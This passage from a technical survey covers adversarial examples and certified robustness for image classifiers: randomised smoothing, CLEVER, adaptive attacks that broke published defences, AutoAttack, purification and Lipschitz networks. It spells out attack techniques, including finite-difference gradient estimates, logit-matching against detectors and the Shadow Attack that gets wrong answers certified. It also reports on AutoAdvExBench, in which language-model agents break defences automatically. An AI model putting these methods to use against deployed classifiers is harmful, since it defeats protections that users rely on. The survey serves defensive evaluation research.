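where $a$ and $b$ are small. Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as a database and its pixels as the records. They add noise to the image or to an early layer, and average the class scores over many runs. A permitted change can then alter each average score only slightly. The answer is certain to stay the same if the leading class's average is more than $e^{2a}$ times the runner-up's, plus $(1 + e^{a})b$. For instance, if $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.01 and the runner-up averages 0.2, the leader needs an average above 0.57.

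Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for a simpler version, which they called randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and runs each copy through an ordinary classifier. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common class. If the ordinary classifier gives that class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change with an $L_2$ length below

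$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share $p$ of the area below it. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, and $R$ is 0.64.

The proof works by finding the ordinary classifier that would lose its majority after the smallest change to the image. With two classes, this worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, which is a distance of 0.64 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving the image by 0.64 puts it on the boundary, where the copies split evenly. No other classifier with the same probabilities can lose its majority sooner, so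 the guarantee holds for any network. It is also the largest guarantee derivable from these two probabilities alone.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to identify the leading class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for $p_A$ with 99.9 per cent confidence, and they take $p_B$ to be $1 - p_A$. If the network assigns 90,000 of the 100,000 copies to the leading class, the limit is about 0.897 and the certified radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.63. The certificate is therefore statistical, with a chance of at most one in a thousand for any given image that the radius is too large.

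On 500 ImageNet pictures, a network smoothed with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ classified 67 per cent correctly, and for 49 per cent its answer was both correct and certified against $L_2$ changes up to 0.5. More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. At a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12 per cent, from a network with 44 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures. The ordinary classifier has to learn from noisy images, or it will do badly on the noisy copies.

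A radius of 0.5 is small for a picture with 150,528 values, because a change of that length, spread evenly, moves each value by only about a third of one level out of 256. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds and only 100 copies for an answer without a certificate.

Researchers had already proposed voting over noisy copies of an input as a defence, but without proof. Smoothing resembles the randomised defences that EOT had broken, and an attacker can use EOT against a smoothed classifier too. However, the attack cannot succeed inside a valid certified radius, no matter how many random draws it averages.

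### CLEVER, an estimate without a guarantee

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that also uses random samples and also works on ImageNet networks. It starts from a valid guarantee. If $m_j(x)$ is the correct class's lead over class $j$, and $L_j$ is the greatest steepness of that lead near the image, then no change shorter than

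$$\min_j \frac{m_j(x)}{L_j}$$

can alter the answer, as long as it stays within the region where $L_j$ applies. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar bound in 2013, but with a steepness for the whole network that was far too large. CLEVER instead measures the gradient at random points near the image, in 500 batches of 1,024, and records the steepest in each batch. It then fits a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to estimate the greatest steepness anywhere in the region.

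Weng and colleagues' own results show that the score is not a reliable lower limit. For 25 per cent of the pictures tested on Inception v3 with the least likely class as the target, the score was larger than an adversarial change that the Carlini and Wagner attack had already found. They note that the differences were fairly small. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4 per cent of pictures.

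Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He imagined a fragile network that first rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects the network's answers, but every gradient that CLEVER samples will almost certainly be zero, so the score will indicate that the network is very robust.

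The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with sudden jumps, but Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, which the theory allows. Random points almost never land on a ramp if it is narrow enough. He added that computer rounding errors can unintentionally have the same effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Randomised smoothing also relies on samples, but it avoids this weakness because it estimates how often a classifier gives a certain answer, and the error of such an estimate has a firm statistical limit for any classifier. There is no similar limit when estimating the highest point of an unknown function, because a narrow peak can lie between the samples.

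Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they had designed the score for people who know how their network works and can therefore use BPDA to get past the rounding. They tried this on an ImageNet network with random target classes. The average score was 0.36 without a defence, 0.26 when they reduced the pixels to eight levels per colour, and 0.28 with JPEG compression, so neither step made the network look more robust. This deals with Goodfellow's example only if the person calculating the score has noticed which step hides the gradient and has a good substitute for that step.

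## 2019 to 2026: how tested defences and certified ones have held up

By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence also tested it against an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests had made the results trustworthy. They chose thirteen defences from recent papers at leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke all of them. The inventors of twelve replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

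The attacks of 2020 used only known techniques, whereas those of 2018 had needed new ones such as BPDA, which replaces a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The 2020 attacks were also consistently simpler than the ones the defence designers had tried. Some designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without modifying the attack to suit their own. Others had combined so many goals in one loss function that an optimiser was unlikely to make progress on all of them.

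### How k-Winners Take All failed

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners Take All, deliberately makes a network's outputs jump. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ is 2, a layer whose outputs are 5, 3, 2.9 and 1 passes on 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a slight change to the image raises the third output to 3.1, the layer passes on 5, 0, 3.1 and 0, so the next layer receives a quite different input. A gradient describes the loss only as far as the next jump, which is usually too close to help an attacker. The inventors reported that an adversarially trained network with this step kept 50.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or 8 pixel levels.

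They had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They had also tried adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. But two networks that start from different random weights can differ greatly internally, so examples made on one often fail to fool the other, even when the other has adversarial examples of its own.

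Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted how the network's scores changed along a random direction and found flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, even for changes of less than 0.1 per cent. The slope on any one stretch was useless, but the loss might still follow a trend over longer distances. An attacker can estimate such a trend by comparing the loss at points on opposite sides of the image:

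$$g(x) \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \times \text{average of } \ \delta\,\big(J(x+\delta, y) - J(x-\delta, y)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the loss jumps up by 0.2 each time a pixel brightens by 0.01, but falls by 0.05 between jumps. At almost any point, the slope suggests darkening the pixel. But from 0.03 below the pixel's original value to 0.03 above it, the loss rises by 0.9, so the attacker should brighten it. (The paper's printed formula averages gradients, which would leave out the jumps, but its text describes an estimate from differences.)

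With 100 steps and 20,000 noise samples per step, the attack cut accuracy from 50.0 to 0.16 per cent. Ordinary PGD training keeps accuracy under attack far higher than that, so the added step had made the training ineffective. The jumps had kept the attack used in training from finding adversarial examples.

### Detectors that recognised particular attacks

Another of the thirteen defences rejects an image if adding random noise changes the gaps between its logits more than usual. *The Odds are Odd*, the paper that introduced it, reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. Existing attacks happened to produce images that stood out on this test. PGD makes the network abnormally confident, while the Carlini and Wagner attack stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the classification.

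Tramèr and colleagues instead took a natural image $x_t$ from another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched:

$$\min_{x'} \ \|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17 per cent of the adversarial images. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of them, although it still rejected some natural images.

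A third defence combined three networks and made random choices for every image. This randomness alone made it misclassify unaltered digits 5 to 10 per cent of the time, so an attacker could submit the same digit repeatedly until the defence made a mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that for any attack, someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. Defensive distillation, for example, had stopped every attack that relied on softmax probabilities. They therefore treat resistance to known attacks as only a sanity check, and argue that people must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence.

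### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Attacks designed by hand take expert time, and they make it hard to compare one paper's results with another's. In 2020 Croce and Hein offered a standard alternative called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without any tuning:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy.
- The same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.
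- An attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- A random search that changes square patches of the image and uses only the network's scores, so it works even if the defence has no useful gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The second attack deals with the problem that made distilled networks look robust. In its basic form, its loss is

$$-\frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z(x)_i}{Z(x)_{(1)} - Z(x)_{(3)}}$$

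where $Z(x)_{(1)}$ and $Z(x)_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 4, 2 and 1 and a correct first class, the loss is −2/3. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −2/3, whereas cross-entropy would round to zero.

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on the models in its public ranking. Its maintainers concede that adaptive attacks can't be standardised, but argue that a fixed test is mostly accurate if the benchmark restricts which kinds of defence may enter. They also accept results from outside adaptive attacks and aim to show the best known robust accuracy for each model. Tramèr and colleagues had less confidence in fixed tests. AutoAttack's creators had tried it on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's team studied, and it only partly succeeded on two that hand-designed attacks broke completely.

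### Three images in four

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench as of July 2026 classified 75.28 per cent of test images correctly under AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 93.6 per cent when the images were unaltered. The PGD-trained network of 2017 scored 45.8 per cent against a weaker attack with the same budget. But progress has slowed. The best figure was already about 71 per cent in early 2024, and all 98 models that Bunzel lists for this test date from 2024 or earlier.

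The leading model adds a step called *MeanSparse* (2024) to an adversarially trained network. If a value inside the network is close to its average over the training images, the step replaces it with that average to stop attackers from exploiting small variations. A constant has a slope of zero, so the step could hide gradients much as rounding did in 2018. The *MeanSparse* paper tests the step with an adaptive attack that penalises changes to the affected values. This attack was stronger than ordinary PGD, but the step still seemed to add robustness. However, the test used ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the one at the top of the ranking, so a better attack may lower the figure of 75.28 per cent.

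Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far adversarial training could go with more computing power. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million computer-generated images, then fitted the loss under attack to a formula of the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

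where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains however large they become. Both $B$ and $E$ are smaller when the generated images are more realistic. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at around 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues' own best model reached about 74 per cent after more than $10^{21}$ operations.

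They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled this model. From this small study, they estimated that people would also score only about 90 per cent on attacked images, because about a tenth no longer fit their original labels. The usual definition assumes that no change within the budget alters what a picture shows. That assumption fails for some 32-by-32 images at a budget of 8/255, so a network marked wrong on one of them may have classified it correctly.

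Robustness also makes networks less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design:

| Images and budget | Models in ranking | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
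| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 points |

The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.4 per cent of unaltered images, about 13 times the best ordinary classifier's error rate of 0.5 per cent. A user who rarely faces attackers might reasonably prefer the ordinary one.

### Compression that redraws the picture

Purification defences try to remove the attacker's changes before an ordinary classifier sees the image. Some compress the image and then restore it, because compression discards fine detail. Attackers had defeated JPEG compression by 2018, but *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that some newer compression methods were harder to defeat.

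These methods use neural networks, which designers can train for two goals, low distortion and high realism. Low distortion means that the restored picture stays close to the original, pixel by pixel. High realism means that restored pictures as a group look like natural photographs. If compression has removed the texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic method invents plausible leaves, while a method trained only for low distortion tends to leave a blur.

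Räber and colleagues attacked both kinds with PGD through the whole system and with several adaptive attacks. For one adaptive attack, they trained a second network to imitate the compression and used its gradients instead of the real ones. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet under the most effective attack. The second row pairs two related methods, Hyperprior for low realism and HiFiC for high realism.

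| Compression method | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | – | 0.2% | – |
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |

The realistic version did better in every pair. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself, not hidden gradients, makes the classifier harder to attack. They think that the invented detail covers up the attacker's changes, and that a classifier trained on natural pictures works better on restored pictures that look natural. They describe the resulting robustness as partial and present realism as an obstacle for future attackers.

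Their caution is justified. Their PGD attacks took ten steps by default, when even 20 to 40 had been too few for k-Winners Take All, and MRIC was tested only with PGD. Even so, at 8/255 these attacks defeated the best method on almost four images in five. At 4/255 its accuracy was 39 per cent, below the 46.7 per cent that adversarially trained ImageNet models average under AutoAttack. Räber and colleagues also describe another purification method, which used a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise). Two researchers broke it and proposed an improved version, but they tested that version only with the attack that had broken the first.

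### Language-model agents as attackers

An adaptive attack requires reading a defence's paper, studying its code and looking for the weak point, which a language-model agent might be able to do. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents the description and code of a defence and asked for adversarial examples that defeat it. Success is easy to check, because anyone can run the defence on the resulting images.

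The benchmark has two parts. For the first part, as originally released in March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched about 612,000 papers and identified 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours' work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The second part consists of 24 defences that Google had rewritten as clear, short exercises for a course.

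In the version presented at ICML in July 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the exercises but only 37 per cent of the real implementations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises, 75 and 79 per cent, but 13 and 30 per cent of the real implementations, so success on the exercises predicted little about success on messy research code.

These figures describe the models of mid-2025. In March 2026 the benchmark's public record of attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so 37 per cent probably understates what they can break in late 2026. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack on one of their implementations does not prove that the defence itself is broken, because they may have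 simplified it or chosen poor settings. Published attacks on some of the defences could also have been in the models' training data, although giving agents the relevant attack paper did not help them much.

### Certified accuracy under $L_\infty$ budgets

As attacks become easier to run, tested defences become more likely to fail, but a valid certificate holds however many agents attack it. Certified accuracy, however, has risen slowly. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues certified 32 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma reported 35.84 per cent, the highest figure in their comparison for networks built from ordinary ReLU units. SortNet, a network designed so that its output never changes by more than its input does, had reached 40.39 per cent. At the smaller perturbation limit of 2/255,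 Melis and colleagues certified 65.08 per cent.

It combines adversarial training with interval bounds. A teacher network first goes through PGD training. A student network of the same design then minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(F_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,F_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,J_{\text{interval}}(x, y)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the student's probabilities on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the original. The second is the loss for the worst logits that the intervals allow. On Tiny ImageNet, lowering $\alpha$ made the student more accurate on ordinary and attacked images. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but below a certain value the student quickly became impossible to certify.

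Defensive distillation also trained one network on another's probabilities. Its failure cannot recur here in the same way, because a separate program checks the finished student network, and the program's proofs do not depend on how the student was trained.

Melis and colleagues also tested both networks with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher kept 41.99 per cent accuracy and the student 36.69 per cent. Since the student's certified accuracy was 35.84 per cent, its true robust accuracy lies between 35.84 and 36.69 per cent. For the teacher, the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so its true robust accuracy might be close to 41.99 per cent or far below it. But the student was much less accurate on unaltered images, at 53.69 per cent compared with the teacher's 73.55 per cent.

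### Networks that cannot stretch a change

SortNet limits how far a change to the input can grow inside the network. For AlexNet, the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds was far too large to certify anything. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network in which every layer has a bound of 1, so the product is also 1. A lead of 0.2 for the correct class then certifies an $L_2$ radius of $0.2/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.141, which is 36/255, the standard budget for networks of this type.

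The main component is the orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Orthogonal layers keep the bound tight because they never shrink a change that an earlier layer has preserved. LipNeXt replaces the usual ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of some numbers and leaves the rest unchanged. It combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting part of the data by one position. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, the only convolutions that preserve every distance are shifts, with or without a change of sign.

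Ordinary training steps would soon make the matrices non-orthogonal. LipNeXt therefore updates each matrix $X$ by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X \exp(\Delta), \qquad \exp(\Delta) \approx I + \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2$$

where $\Delta$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. In two dimensions, $\exp(\Delta)$ is a rotation. For a turn of 0.03 radians, the short formula lengthens a vector by only about one part in ten million. Larger updates use more terms, and the program removes the accumulated error after each pass through the training data.

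Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million weights, while LipNeXt's largest has about two billion. The table lists its results next to those for $L_\infty$ budgets. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Network | Images and budget | Unaltered | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MeanSparse* | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | – |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |
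| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 36/255 | 85.0% | – | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 36/255 | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet, $L_2$ 36/255 | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet, $L_2$ 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

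LipNeXt's 81.7 per cent does not mean that it is more robust than the RobustBench leader, because the two scores allow changes of different sizes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of 1.74, about 12 times LipNeXt's budget. Spread evenly across the image, LipNeXt's budget changes each value by about two-thirds of one pixel level.

In 2019, randomised smoothing certified 49 per cent of ImageNet pictures at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5. LipNeXt certifies fewer pictures at a smaller radius, but its certificates have no chance of error from random sampling and need one run of the network instead of about 100,000. LipNeXt also improved steadily with size, unlike earlier networks of its type.

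### Certificates and random seeds

Two networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training can differ widely in how many inputs can be certified. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks in the ordinary way until each reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They tried to certify 100 digits for each network, with a limit of five minutes per digit. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3 per cent of the digits per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

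Le and Cao compare this with eleven papers on certified robustness, including *LipNeXt*. The largest improvements reported in these papers range from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval. Le and Cao find such improvements unconvincing because a lucky random seed could account for them.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Average certified robustness dropped from 81.6 per cent at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008, or about 30 points for each extra 0.001. A spread of 28.9 points may therefore mean only that the networks' limits typically differ by about 0.001. The budgets were also far smaller than the 0.1 or 0.3 that certified training handles on MNIST, and none of the ten networks had been trained that way. Le and Cao make a good case for training several networks and reporting the spread, but they have not measured it for the methods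 they criticise. The variation also does not weaken any particular certificate, since each one applies to a single trained network.

### Attacks outside the budget

Gilmer and others argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that anyone who studies attack rules for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation in which those rules apply. Norm budgets often fail this test. For example, people who crop and blur pictures to get phishing pages past a detector have no reason to keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value, so a certificate that covers only small changes would not stop them.

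Mangal and colleagues defend such budgets as a minimum requirement. Their argument is a good reason not to trust a model that fails the test, but passing does not make a model secure. The objection to these budgets applies equally to tested defences, which rely on the same ones.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can even exploit certificates. Their Shadow Attack makes changes that are far larger than the certified budget but hard to notice, because they resemble soft shadows. For a wrong class $t$, it minimises

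$$\text{loss}(x+\delta, t) + \lambda_c\,C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta) + \lambda_s\,D(\delta)$$

The penalty $C$ limits the overall shift in each colour, $TV$ keeps neighbouring pixels' changes similar, and $D$ makes the red, green and blue changes match, so the picture becomes lighter or darker without changing hue. Against randomised smoothing, the attack averages the loss over 400 noisy copies. This moves the picture far enough into the wrong class's region that nearly all the noisy copies get the same wrong label.

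The smoothed classifier then certifies the wrong answer. In one example it labelled a black swan "hook" with a large certified radius. On CIFAR-10 with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, the average radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, attacked images had smaller radii than natural ones at two of the three noise levels, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes.

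Ghiasi and colleagues point out that the certificates remain technically correct, because no small change to the attacked image alters its label. A certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so the label can still be wrong. This limits Wong and Kolter's idea of rejecting any image without a certificate, because someone who takes a large certified radius as a sign of a correct label could trust an attacked image more than a natural one.

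### Language models

Tests and proofs for image classifiers both need an agreed set of permitted changes and a correct label, and language models often have neither. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting every word can preserve it, so the number of changed words is an even poorer guide to whether the meaning has changed than a pixel norm is for images. Free-text answers also have no single correct version, and people may disagree about whether a given answer is a failure. In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that language models have made the field's problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, although progress had been slow even on small changes to images.

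Many of these models now accept images as well as text, which also exposes them to the older kind of attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the available defences and finds none that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for such systems. Adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of change that were absent from training. Bartoldson and colleagues also point out that large language models are already expensive to train, even without adversarial training.
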